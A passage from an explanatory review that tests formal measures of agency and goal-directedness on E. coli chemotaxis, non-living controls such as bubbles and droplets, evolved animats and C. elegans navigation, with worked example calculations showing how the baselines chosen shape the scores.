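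In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on the study, Endres (2026) calls the work compelling but suggests that cells may not need the information they lose. He cites earlier work in which varying the noise over a wide range changed a fitted model of drift by only a few percent. Noise may even help, because it produces occasional very long runs that could carry cells to new patches of food. He also asks for simulations that include the detailed biochemistry, since the study's results rely mainly on information theory.

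In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, ideal cells climbed much faster than real cells with the same swimming speed and run length, so better sensing would probably bring some benefit. Speed increases with the square root of information, so a cell with 1% of the available information climbs at about a tenth of the ideal speed. If real cells do not need to climb faster, either the drawbacks of better sensing outweigh its benefits or factors other than climbing speed also matter.

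Mattingly and colleagues list several possible reasons why cells fall short of the physical limit on sensing. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, and its clusters contain receptors for many chemicals, which weakens the response to each one. Amplifying a signal may add noise and use energy. Laboratory strains descend from cells that researchers selected for migrating in groups. These groups create steep gradients as they eat, so the cells may never have needed sensitive receptors. If some individual cells or mutants came close to the limit, that would show that the chemistry allows better sensing and that drawbacks or other objectives keep most cells from reaching it.

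### Efficient use of a poor signal

The 2021 and 2024 findings are compatible because they describe different stages of the signaling pathway. The cell loses most of the available information between the arrival of molecules and the activity of CheA, but it makes good use of the rest between CheA and the motors. It could therefore respond well to its internal signal and still make slow progress.

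Whether *E. coli* looks like a good optimiser therefore depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. If the agent begins at the kinase, and the kinase's noise counts as part of the environment, it performs at about two-thirds of the optimum. If it begins at the cell's surface, it performs at perhaps a tenth of the optimum in shallow gradients. Abel and colleagues argued in general that agency depends on the choice of boundary, and here that choice changes a measured result several-fold. Anyone who compares an organism's behaviour with an ideal agent's has to state which observations the ideal agent receives.

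The internal noise also makes it harder to interpret receptor activity as a belief. Mattingly and colleagues warn that the kinase's activity is not necessarily the cell's estimate of the signal, and that its variation is not the cell's uncertainty. They argue that later steps may extract the estimate from how the activity changes over time. Nakamura and Kobayashi, by contrast, equate the activity at each moment with a probability. Their filter allows for noise in the readings, and they note that noise from methylation would enter the equations in the same way, so the two accounts could still agree approximately. An exact match is unlikely, so Virgo and colleagues' exact test would probably find no changing beliefs in the cell.

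### Different objectives, the same response

In all these models, the measure of the cell's performance is how fast it climbs the gradient. Strong and colleagues preferred this objective partly because bacteria compete, and the first to reach the food may benefit most. They excluded landscapes with many peaks and did not model the competition itself.

Other objectives also account for the measured response. Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, treated chemotaxis as a game against nature, in which the environment may be the worst possible one for the cell's strategy. They looked for the response that guarantees the highest minimum uptake of attractant across all patterns of concentration in space and time. This "maximin" response is the one that experimenters observe.

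The two kinds of objective can favor different responses. Suppose one response collects 10 units of food in a steady gradient and 1 unit in a rapidly changing one, while another collects 5 units in both. If the two environments are equally common, the first response has the higher average (5.5 units against 5), but the second is the maximin choice because its minimum is higher (5 units against 1).

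Explanations of the same chemistry also differ between the two objectives. Biologists usually explain adaptation as a way to keep the receptors sensitive over a wide range of concentrations. In Celani and Vergassola's account, evolution favoured adaptation because it protects the cell against unpredictable changes in its surroundings. In Nakamura and Kobayashi's, methylation is the part of a filter that takes the cell's own turns into account. Measuring the methyl groups more precisely would not show which explanation is correct.

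Clark and Grant (2005), in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior*, found that optimising another objective also produces a response close to the measured one. Their objective combines how quickly cells move up a gradient with how well they stay where the concentration is highest. These aims conflict, because a response that is best for one is poor for the other.

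A single strategy can thus be the best, or nearly the best, for several objectives. Conversely, two organisms could pursue the same objective equally well while responding to attractants in quite different ways. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* (Godány, Khatri and Goldstein, 2017) simulated cells in food supplies that varied randomly in space and time. In its "speculator" strategy, a cell compares the present concentration with the long-term average, tumbles persistently to stay where it is if the present concentration is higher, and swims away if it is lower. Where food was patchy but changed slowly, this strategy did as well as *E. coli*'s. It also explains the behaviour of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*.

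An objective also leads to a definite strategy only given an assumption about the environment, and natural environments vary greatly. The review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* describes bursts of food that come from dying plankton and are stretched into filaments by turbulence, and steady leaks around which the concentration is inversely proportional to the distance from the source. The exponential gradient that Nakamura and Kobayashi assumed can arise near a flat surface if the chemical breaks down at a uniform rate. Nobody knows how often *E. coli*'s ancestors met each of these environments. Anyone inferring the cell's goal from its response therefore has to guess, and a different guess can lead to a different goal.

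Experiments could rule out some of the candidates. Researchers can change the cell's memory by altering how much CheR and CheB it makes, then compare the altered strains with normal cells in many kinds of gradient. If selection favoured the fastest climb in steady gradients, normal cells should climb those gradients fastest. If it favoured collecting the most food in the worst environment, some altered strains could outperform normal cells in steady gradients, but each should collect less food in at least one environment than normal cells do in their own worst environment.

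## Applying the measures to a bacterium and to non-living controls

The physicists' models do not settle which goal a formal measure of agency would attribute to *E. coli*, but the calculation is short for a simplified cell. This cell is hypothetical, and its scores are calculated from the published definitions, not measured in an experiment.

### Scoring two candidate goals

The cell swims along a line, either up or down a gradient of attractant. At each step it tumbles with probability 0.08 if it is heading up and 0.12 if it is heading down, and otherwise it runs. A tumble makes its next heading random. Real cells tumble about once a second, so one step lasts about a tenth of a second. Suppose first that the analyst observes the cell just after it enters the gradient, when it is equally likely to be heading up or down.

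Take the goal "be heading up next". A cell that is heading up does best to run. One that is heading down does best to tumble, which gives it an even chance of turning round. The better action raises the chance of success by one half in both situations, so each maximum-entropy policy takes it equally often in both. The real cell takes it with probability 0.92 on the way up and 0.12 on the way down, an average of 0.52. MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than coin flips do, is therefore:

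ln 2 − *H*(0.52) = 0.6931 − 0.6923 = 0.0008 nats

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a choice between two actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*.

For the goal "keep swimming", running is always the better action, and the cell runs on 90% of steps:

ln 2 − *H*(0.90) = 0.6931 − 0.3251 = 0.368 nats

The second score is about 460 times the first. Goals that depend on heading and action can score at most 0.370 nats, and "keep swimming" reaches more than 99% of that. But biologists would not accept it as an answer for a normal cell.

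The problem is worse for a mutant that tumbles on 1% of steps regardless of its heading. This mutant cannot navigate, yet it scores 0.637 nats for "keep swimming", close to the maximum of 0.693. Its score for "be heading up next" is correctly zero.

### What the baseline decides

These scores depend on MEG's baseline for comparison, which is a cell that chooses at random. Such a cell would tumble on half its steps, or about five times a second. A real cell tumbles much less often. That is the most predictable fact about it, and "keep swimming" captures it. Any policy that competently pursues "be heading up next" tumbles on more than half the steps on which it is heading down, but the real cell tumbles on 12% of them.

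The analyst could instead compare the cell with its own default, as Nakamura and Kobayashi's control cost does. The default is a tumble probability of 0.10, which researchers could measure in a solution with no gradient. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from it is 0.0024 nats when the cell is heading up and 0.0021 when it is heading down, averaging 0.0022. If the policies for each goal also start from the default and depart from it as far as the data require, "be heading up next" accounts for nearly all of the 0.0022 nats. "Keep swimming" accounts for none, because the cell's average tumble rate equals its default. The ranking of the two goals has reversed, although the cell and the goals are the same.

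| Score in nats per step | Normal cell, equally likely to head up or down | Normal cell, long track | Mutant that tumbles on 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, "be heading up next" | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0 |
| MEG, "keep swimming" | 0.368 | 0.377 | 0.637 |
| Response to heading, compared with the cell's default | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0 |

The middle column shows the result of following the cell for a long time. The cell turns from up to down on 4% of steps and from down to up on 6%, so it settles into heading up 60% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues average over the situations that a system's own behaviour creates, which makes the score for "be heading up next" 25 times higher. Some of the increase reflects real success at climbing. But a cell that ignored the gradient and tumbled on 10% of steps would still score 0.013 nats if it happened to be heading up in 60% of the record, because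 running is the better action for a cell that is heading up, and cells mostly run anyway.

The uniform baseline also makes the result depend on the camera's frame rate. If the analyst records twice as often, the tumble probabilities per step fall to about 0.04 and 0.06. The MEG score for "keep swimming" over the same stretch of time then rises from 0.37 to 0.99 nats, while the response to heading stays at about 0.002. When an organism acts in continuous time, the choice between two options at each step is partly an artifact of how the analyst divides time into steps.

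An analyst who uses a default baseline must first measure the default. The analyst must also check the direction of the response, because a cell that swam away from attractants would show the same 0.0022 nats. These calculations treat each step as a separate decision, and the numbers would change if the model let the cell plan several steps ahead.

### The same record as agent or device

To apply the test in *Agents and Devices* to the same cell, suppose the agent hypothesis contains one goal, "keep swimming", with an unknown error rate. The device hypothesis learns a separate tumble rate for each of two contexts, heading up and heading down. The device hypothesis is correct by construction.

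In a typical ten-step record, the cell might head up five times without tumbling and down five times with one tumble. The probability of this record is 1/110 under the agent hypothesis and 1/6 × 1/30, or 1/180, under the device hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the record raises the probability of "agent" to 62%.

More data make this worse at first. If the cell tumbles in exactly the expected proportions, the odds in favour of "agent" rise to about 6 to 1 after about 220 steps, because the agent hypothesis has only one rate to learn. The device hypothesis predicts each step better, but only by 0.0022 nats, so the odds become even only after about 1,450 steps, or nearly two and a half minutes. After 3,000 steps, they favour "device" by about 22 to 1. The normal cell's 29.5-second track from the 1972 experiment would contain about 295 steps, close to the point where the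 odds most favour the wrong hypothesis.

This "agent" verdict would also mean very little, because an agent that always prefers to run and errs at an unknown rate makes exactly the same predictions as a device that tumbles at an unknown constant rate. If the analyst added that device to the collection, only the prior weights would distinguish the two. Before accepting a goal attribution, an analyst should therefore check whether the goal predicts different actions in different situations, which "keep swimming" does not.

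### Scoring whole tracks

Biologists usually judge navigation by where an organism goes rather than by its separate decisions. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) applies this approach to real *E. coli* and is the nearest thing to a published agency score for the bacterium. Lee and McShea wanted to advance a philosophical debate and did not test a method for AI, although they suggest comparing successive generations of robots in the same way.

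They turned persistence and plasticity, the two kinds of robustness that McShea had described, into numbers. Persistence is:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the share of moves that would go towards the goal by chance. *R* is one half in open space but can be higher near the wall of a dish, because a cell that cannot go outwards tends to go inwards whether or not food attracts it. Perfect pursuit scores 1 and random movement scores 0.

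For plasticity, they plotted the length of each track against its starting distance from the goal and divided 1 by the slope of the line. An organism that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one whose track grows by two units for each extra unit of starting distance scores 0.5.

The bacteria swam in a channel with a linear gradient of α-methylaspartate, the attractant they cannot use as food. Lee and McShea recorded each cell's position along the gradient every half second and discarded tracks shorter than two seconds. Persistence was about 0.04 through most of the channel, meaning about 52% of moves went up the gradient. Distinguishing this from chance with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,400 independent moves, and successive moves within a run are not independent.

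To measure plasticity, they had to define where the goal was, so they drew an arbitrary line across the channel and used only the tracks that reached it. The plasticity score was 0.71 with the line in one position and 0.50 with it further up the gradient.

Using only successful tracks is a serious weakness. A mutant that hardly ever tumbles would reach the line only when it happened to be pointing that way, but it would then swim almost straight there and score close to 1, higher than a normal cell. This suggests that the missing tracks can bias the slope, although Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect that. Persistence does not have this flaw, because the mutant's moves up and down the gradient would cancel out.

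Lee and McShea also tested a person, who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. Over 40 trials, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and plasticity was 0.18. The person scored higher than the bacteria on one measure and lower on the other. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two because the tasks were so different. For example, the person could usually feel the heat only within about four grid squares and had to search blindly beyond that. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

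Both measures assume that the analyst already knows the goal. Lee and McShea say that the scores cannot decide whether a system is goal-directed, and they set no threshold. The scores can show how well a cell reaches a place the analyst has chosen, but not whether reaching that place is the cell's goal.

### How much better than a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, also score complete journeys, but they treat the result as a measure of intelligence. Their search efficiency, *K*, compares the cost of reaching a goal by a random walk with the cost to the organism:

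*K* = log₁₀ (random walk's cost / organism's cost)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold saving. The analyst must first specify the possible states, the available moves and the resources each one uses, the physical constraints, the goal, and how far ahead the organism can look.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's single-celled example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, not a bacterium. It crawls towards a chemical signal, covering ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, in about 100 seconds. They estimate from measurements of amoebas wandering without a signal that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover the same distance, which gives a *K* of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for the random walk halves that time and lowers *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00.

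*K* rises with the length of the journey, although they say that it corrects automatically for the difficulty of the task. A random walk takes time proportional to the square of the distance, while an organism that climbs at a steady speed takes time proportional to the distance. If the amoeba kept up its speed over a journey ten times as long, *K* would rise by one point with no change in the amoeba. Similarly, the invented bacterium has a *K* of about 1.3 over the distance that it could cover in 1,000 steps without turning, and about 2.3 over ten times that distance.

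The second example shows how much *K* can depend on the assumed random search. Flatworms that lose their heads in a barium solution can grow new, barium-tolerant heads in 37 days. About 2,700 of their genes change activity in the process. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these genes and that a blind search would have to try every combination, which gives a *K* of about 21. The actual number of genes required is unknown, and if it were five, the same calculation would give a *K* of about 9.

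Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as its null model, and they argue that using the measure forces researchers to state their assumptions openly. It does, but those assumptions then largely determine the result.

### A condition that agents have to meet

Tracks can also mislead because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, therefore look at how a system transforms its inputs. They divide systems into three classes:

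- Class I systems respond directly to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states that carry information about past inputs, but the rule for combining past and present stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

In symbols, the simplest Class III system is:

response = *T*ₜ(input) + noise

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, response)

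*T* is the rule that turns inputs into responses, and *G* describes how each response changes that rule. Kagan and colleagues argue that every agent must belong to Class III but that not everything in Class III is an agent, so their test can rule agency out but cannot establish it.

They simulated one system from each class. The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For the Class III example, they added slow controls that adjust the memristor's sensitivity and baseline according to its recent activity, imitating a biological receptor. They also suggest ways to tell the systems apart. Plotting output against input gives a loop if the system has memory, and the loop shifts over time if the system also adapts. Fitting a straight line to short stretches of data shows whether sensitivity changes.

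They did not classify a bacterium, but *E. coli* closely resembles the third example. The simulated device raises its baseline when its average activity falls below a target, much as methylation restores the activity of the cell's receptors. By this analogy, the bacterium belongs to Class III and passes the test.

But the boundary between the second and third classes depends on the description. Treating methylation as part of the rule gives a rule that changes, while treating it as an internal state gives a fixed set of equations with memory, which is Class II. The simulated device allows the same two descriptions, since its slow controls also follow fixed equations. Abel and colleagues pointed out that somebody has to decide what counts as adaptation, and here that decision changes the class of a well-understood organism.

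The proposed measurements don't resolve this. Kagan and colleagues allow a Class I system's sensitivity to drift for outside reasons, so either a failing battery or adaptation could cause a drifting response. They also classify thermostats inconsistently, putting the ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is the same device, in Class II. The thermostat they simulated follows a fixed timetable and ignores its input.

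### Bubbles that rise

If a bacterium scores high on a measure, researchers need to know how something without a goal scores. Sceptics of bacterial agency often mention steam bubbles in boiling water. A bubble jiggles as it rises, and it grows and sometimes divides. One could describe it as maximising its volume the way a bacterium maximises its sugar.

The bubble scores higher than real bacteria on most of the behavioural measures. If an analyst treats each step up or down as a decision, a bubble that always rises gets the maximum MEG score of 0.69 nats for the goal of being higher. Its persistence is 1, against 0.04 for real bacteria, and its plasticity is also 1. Random collisions with water molecules would take about 160,000 years to carry a millimetre-wide bubble ten centimetres, but buoyancy does it in less than a second, so the bubble's *K* is about 13.

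Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random walk must respect the same physical constraints as the system it is compared with. If buoyancy counts as a constraint, the random bubble rises too and *K* drops to zero. But the chemistry that steers an amoeba is also physical, so the analyst has to decide which physical processes belong to the surroundings and which to the organism's policy before calculating *K*.

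Experiments can at least rule out volume as the goal. Before a whole pan of water boils, bubbles that form at the hot base rise into cooler water, where the steam condenses and they collapse. They keep rising even though it destroys them. An experiment in free fall would be less informative. The water pressure no longer decreases with height, so rising would not make a bubble expand, and the bubble also stops rising. The difference in pressure causes both the movement and the expansion, so removing it changes two things at once. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the bubble stopped rising because rising would no longer increase its volume. *Discovering Agents* avoids this problem by requiring interventions that cut one causal link and leave the others alone.

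The essay *The ground of optimization* discusses a similar case, a ball in a valley. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances. The ball qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and does so again if someone pushes it. The essay accepts this result and distinguishes systems by degree. A robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance. The robot is also retargetable, which means that a tiny change to its memory would make it send the ball somewhere else, whereas no comparably small change would make a ball on its own roll to a different place.

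Retargetability separates the bacterium from the bubble fairly well. Disabling one receptor changes which chemicals a cell pursues. A bubble has no such part and no equivalent of the cell's memory. Both differences are internal, so methods that use only tracks cannot detect them.

Some people think even this is not enough. They argue that evolution did the optimising and the bacterium only carries out the result, since it cannot learn a new strategy when its old one stops working. On that view, which is close to the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the bacterium and the bubble should both test negative.

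### Droplets that solve mazes

Chemotactic droplets are a harder control because they follow chemical gradients, as the bacterium does, without being alive. In 2010 the chemist Bartosz Grzybowski and his colleagues filled a small maze with an alkaline solution, put a gel soaked in acid at one exit, and placed an oily droplet containing a fatty acid at the other end. Acid spread from the gel through the maze, and the droplet followed the gradient to the exit by the shortest route. On the droplet's more alkaline side, more of the fatty acid turned into a soap-like substance that lowered the surface tension. The uneven tension set up flows that carried the droplet towards the acid.

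The grid-world version of *Agents and Devices* would probably classify the droplet as an agent. The devices in that version predict each move from the kind of cell ahead and the previous move. This information would not explain a direct route through several junctions, but the goal "reach the acid" would explain it. A device that moves towards greater acidity would predict the route as well as that goal does. A device family for chemotaxis must therefore include rules that respond to the local gradient, for bacteria as well as for droplets. Otherwise, classifying the system as an agent only shows that it can sense something the devices cannot.

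The intervention test has a similar difficulty. Suppose an experimenter moves the acid to another exit and waits for a new gradient to form. If the analyst describes the droplet's policy as a list of turns to take at each junction, the policy has changed, and the droplet appears to adapt to the consequences of its actions. If the analyst describes it as a rule that maps local acidity to direction of movement, the policy has not changed. The second description is better because it covers both experiments with one rule, but the analyst has to think of it.

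Whether the droplet is a negative control depends on which view of goals is used as the ground truth. It has no ancestors that selection could have favoured, so it has no goal on the selected-effect view. But it reaches the acid from different starting points, as the robust-outcome view requires, so researchers who accept that view would have to count "seeks acid" as correct.

### Animats with known wiring

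Simulated organisms avoid some of these disputes, because their makers know how they work and what selection favoured. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved in a small computer world where blocks fall from above. An animat can move left or right, and its fitness depends on catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain has at most eight on/off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

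Albantakis compares two of the animats that perform perfectly. In one, signals pass only forwards from sensors to motors, while in the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits both perfectly, and any score based only on which blocks an animat catches must be the same for both.

Albantakis argues that only the second animat contains an entity with a boundary of its own. Her argument uses integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. The measure is zero for any network whose signals pass only forwards, however well it performs. Of the 13 strains that performed perfectly, 6 had evolved feedback. The animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder task, where they had to tell apart four block sizes. But she does not attribute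 goals of their own even to these animats, because she thinks having goals would require vastly more mechanisms.

If Albantakis is right, a method that attributes a goal to either animat has produced a false positive. If a goal is whatever selection favoured, the attribution is exactly correct for both animats, because the programmer wrote the selection rule. Records of the animats' movements could not settle the question even in principle because, as she points out, a network without feedback can perform any task if it has enough elements and time.

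She raises a related doubt about methods that look for information inside a system. Researchers can measure how much an animat's internal states reveal about the blocks beyond what its sensors currently show. In a similar task, larger animats reached about 0.6 bits. But this number measures what an observer could learn from the animat's brain, which the animat may not use to choose its moves. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the internal states and see whether the behaviour changes. They can do this completely for a system of eight elements but only partly for the bacterium.

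The animats are most useful for testing whether a method can identify the right goal. A researcher could drop blocks of size 2, which the animats never encountered while they evolved. The stated goal doesn't cover these blocks, but the animats' wiring still determines every move. If a method had inferred "catch anything smaller than size 3" from the original tracks, its prediction would be right for some of the 13 strains and wrong for others, and the researcher could count the errors.

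## What is known about how the worm navigates

An animat's wiring determines every move it makes. Biologists also have a wiring diagram for *C. elegans*, but they cannot yet predict the worm's behaviour from it. Most of what they know about its navigation comes from tracking crawling worms and from disabling or stimulating particular neurons.

### Two ways to steer

The worm crawls lying on one side, so bending its body towards its back or its belly swings it left or right. It smells and tastes with its head. *A computational model of internal representations of chemical gradients in environments* points out that the two neurons that sense salt lie close together, so the worm cannot easily compare the concentrations in two places at once. Like the bacterium, it has to compare readings over time. Crawling forwards reveals how the concentration changes along its path, and swinging its head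 from side to side probably reveals how it changes across the path.

Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, connect these comparisons with two steering strategies:

- In the biased random walk, the worm makes sharp turns more often when conditions along its path are getting worse. It typically crawls backwards for a few seconds, bends its head deeply and sets off in a new direction. These turns often come in clusters called pirouettes.
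- In weathervaning, the worm keeps crawling forwards and curves gradually towards the better side.

Jonathan Pierce-Shimomura and his colleagues described pirouettes in 1999, and in 2009 Yuichi Iino and Kazushi Yoshida reported that worms use both strategies in parallel. Worms may also have other strategies. According to *Efficient pheromone navigation via antagonistic detectors in Caenorhabditis elegans male*, males following a pheromone also use sensors in their tails.

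Both strategies take a worm up a gradient, so biologists have used mutants to separate their effects. The study *NPR-9, a Galanin-Like G-Protein Coupled Receptor* describes mutants that rarely reverse, although they can still turn. They were poor at finding diacetyl, an odour that attracts normal worms. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied mutants that cannot make tyramine, a chemical messenger released by a pair of neurons called RIM. These mutants weathervaned normally, but they timed and directed their sharp turns badly and performed poorly with all four odours tested. When the researchers restored tyramine in RIM alone, the worms navigated normally again. This suggests that worms need tyramine for well-directed sharp turns but not for weathervaning, and that weathervaning cannot make up for faulty turns.

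To apply a formal method to worm tracks, the analyst has to list the actions available to the worm. A list made for bacteria, with only running and tumbling, would leave out weathervaning, the worm's gradual curving, and the method would treat those curves as noise.

### From sensors to muscles

The worm senses salt mainly with a pair of neurons called ASE, many odours with AWC, and temperature with AFD. Some sensory neurons become active when a stimulus increases and others when it decreases. AWC, for example, becomes less active when an attractive odour arrives and more active when the odour goes away.

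The sensory neurons send signals to a layer of interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons), including AIA, AIB, AIY and AIZ. From there, signals reach command neurons such as AVA, which control reversals, and neurons such as SMB and SMD, which bend the head.

The evidence is strongest for the sensory neurons. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-dependent navigation strategies and neural computations in Caenorhabditis elegans*, genetically altered worms so that light would activate AWC, then gave them five-second pulses of light as they crawled through an odour. The worms' response to light was close to a mirror image of their response to the odour, as expected if activating AWC has the same effect as removing the odour. Because the experimenters controlled the light, the result shows that activating AWC caused the response.

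Biologists know less about the middle of the pathway. Haley and Chalasani note that activity in the sensory neurons does not predict exactly when a worm will reverse, whereas AVA's activity matches both the start and the end of a reversal. The decision must therefore happen between them. AIB and RIM appear to combine the sensory signal with the rest of the network's ongoing activity, so the same smell can produce a turn one time and not another.

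Chen and colleagues disabled five kinds of interneuron, one at a time, and found that all five contributed to both strategies. Worms without one of them, AIZ, could not climb the odour gradient. The tyramine mutants, however, lost only their well-directed sharp turns, so the two strategies probably share neurons early in the pathway and separate later.

*A Circuit for Gradient Climbing in C. elegans Chemotaxis* (Larsch, Flavell and colleagues, 2015) identifies a circuit in the worm that detects small increases in odour over a wide range of concentrations without saturating. The bacterium achieves something similar with the methyl groups on its receptors.

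### How experience changes the target

Worms are naturally attracted to butanone, an odour given off by some of the bacteria they eat. In the 2024 study, Chen and colleagues exposed one group of worms to butanone together with food (appetitive training) and another to butanone during repeated periods of starvation (aversive training). They left a third group untrained. They then tracked all three groups in a chamber with odour sensors, so they could estimate the concentration each worm met along its path.

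They fitted a statistical model to the tracks. At each step, the model worm either makes a sharp turn or continues to weathervane. The probability of a sharp turn is:

P(turn) = *m* + (*M* − *m*) / (1 + exp(*K*·*C* + *H*·θ))

Here *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest possible probabilities of a turn, *C* is the record of recent concentrations, and θ is the record of recent changes in heading. *K* and *H* are weights that the researchers estimate from the data. If *m* is 0.02 and *M* is 0.20, the worm turns with probability 0.04 when a rising concentration makes the sum in the exponent 2, and with probability 0.18 when a falling concentration makes it −2. Another set of weights determines how strongly the worm curves in response to a difference in concentration across its path.

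The two kinds of training affected different aspects of navigation. Appetitive training mainly strengthened the biased random walk, by making the probability of a sharp turn depend more on recent changes in concentration. Aversive training weakened weathervaning, so the worms were more likely to crawl straight ahead regardless of how the odour concentration differed from side to side. It also altered the timing of their response to concentration changes along their path. The aversively trained worms lost most of their attraction to butanone, but on average they did not crawl down the gradient away from it.

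The differences were clear enough that the researchers could identify a group's training from new tracks, by finding which of the three fitted models made those tracks most probable. With long enough recordings, this method was correct more than 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The usual measure, which compares how many tracks go up and down the gradient, was less accurate for every length of recording.

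This suggests a calibration test for methods that attribute goals. A researcher could run a method on the tracks without the training records and check whether it correctly ranks the worms' attraction to butanone as highest after appetitive training and lowest after aversive training. A method would be wrong if it classified the aversively trained worms as fleeing from butanone. But the test could not show whether training had changed what the worms want or what they expect. A worm that has always wanted food, and has learned that butanone signals food, might crawl exactly like one that has come to value butanone itself.

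Appetitively trained worms with defective AIB neurons used both strategies much less, according to the model's fitted weights, but still climbed the gradient reasonably well. Chen and colleagues suggest that these mutants may move in ways the model does not describe.

Salt gives a simpler test, because experience can reverse the direction in which a worm crawls. Chen, Pillow and Leifer (2025), in *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis*, raised worms at a salt concentration of 50 millimolar. The worms crawled toward higher concentrations in a gradient from 0 to 50 millimolar, and toward lower ones in a gradient from 50 to 100. A method tested only on the first gradient might attribute the goal "more salt", which the second gradient would contradict. The goal "the concentration it grew up in" fits both. Someone who defines goals by what natural selection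 favoured could still say the goal is food, because the worms had always eaten at that concentration.

### Does the worm aim its turns?

If sharp turns were completely random, about half of all runs would start in the right direction. The actual share is higher and depends on the stimulus. *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans* reports that 78% of runs started in the right direction when worms were avoiding the odour 2-nonanone, compared with 59% when they were navigating by salt.

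Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that the worm alternates between two internal states. In the steering state, which lasts 8.1 seconds on average, it crawls quickly and makes few sharp turns. In the turning state, which lasts 4.6 seconds, it slows down and turns repeatedly. A falling concentration of an attractant makes it more likely to enter the turning state, and a rising one makes it more likely to leave. The worm can therefore turn at random, without knowing which way it is facing, until it happens to head in a direction where the concentration rises and it becomes more likely to resume steering.

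To test this, they fitted several models to some of their tracks and compared how well each predicted the rest. A two-state model did much better than a one-state model, and adding a third or fourth state did not significantly improve the predictions. A model that switched between states regardless of concentration did about as badly as the one-state model, so the switching had to depend on what the worm sensed. In the tracks, 62% of turning bouts ended with the worm facing up the gradient, compared with 53% of single turns.

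Kramer and colleagues found that worms also partly aim individual turns. They combined each worm's heading before a turn with the angle of a different turn, chosen at random from the same recording. The real turns pointed worms towards an attractive odour more often than the shuffled ones did, whereas random turning would have produced no difference. Worms that were further off course made larger turns, and they chose the correct side slightly more often than chance. *A multi-animal tracker for studying complex behaviors* had already reported that worms on a good heading tend to keep it through a pirouette, while those off course change direction more.

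Kramer and colleagues recorded brain activity in 32 moving worms, identifying about 102 neurons in each. The activity of neurons called SAA during a reversal helped to predict the direction of the turn that followed. Worms without SAA started their runs in apparently random directions. This is good evidence that SAA helps to direct turns, but Kramer and colleagues could not establish whether the worm sets the angle of a turn in advance or keeps sensing the odour and stops turning at the right moment.

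Both explanations could be partly right. Kramer and colleagues also found that worms were more likely to reverse again if a turn left them facing in a bad direction, as the two-state account predicts. Part of the disagreement may come from how the groups count turns. The 2025 study counts a turn whenever the worm's track changes heading by more than 50 degrees, while Kramer and colleagues treat a reversal and the bend that follows it as one event. Under the 2025 study's rule, the start of a reversal might count as a separate turn, which would hide some of the aiming that happens at the end of the event.

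Chen and colleagues also tested whether switching between states helps worms navigate. They simulated worms that turned as real worms do in each state, and used reinforcement learning to adjust only how switching depended on the latest change in odour concentration. The reward was higher the closer the simulated worm was to the odour's source, minus a penalty for switching. More simulated worms reached the source with the learned rule than when they switched regardless of the odour or stayed in one state.

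This is good evidence that switching would help a worm whose goal was to reach the source. But the researchers gave the program that goal, just as the physicists gave their ideal bacteria the goal of climbing quickly, so the simulation cannot confirm that real worms have it. They also added the switching penalty to make the time spent in each state resemble that of real worms, so the resemblance does not independently support the model.

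The two states also matter for comparing agents with devices. If an analyst's devices respond only to the present concentration, they will be bad at predicting long bouts of turning, so a goal might look like the better explanation merely because the devices have no memory.

### Why the wiring diagram is not enough

The worm's wiring is unusually consistent. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that biologists can identify the same neurons in every hermaphrodite, with largely the same connections. However, a wiring diagram can mislead about what a connection does. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

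In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons in the heads of 113 worms one at a time, for half a second or less, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable connection. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram showed no response.

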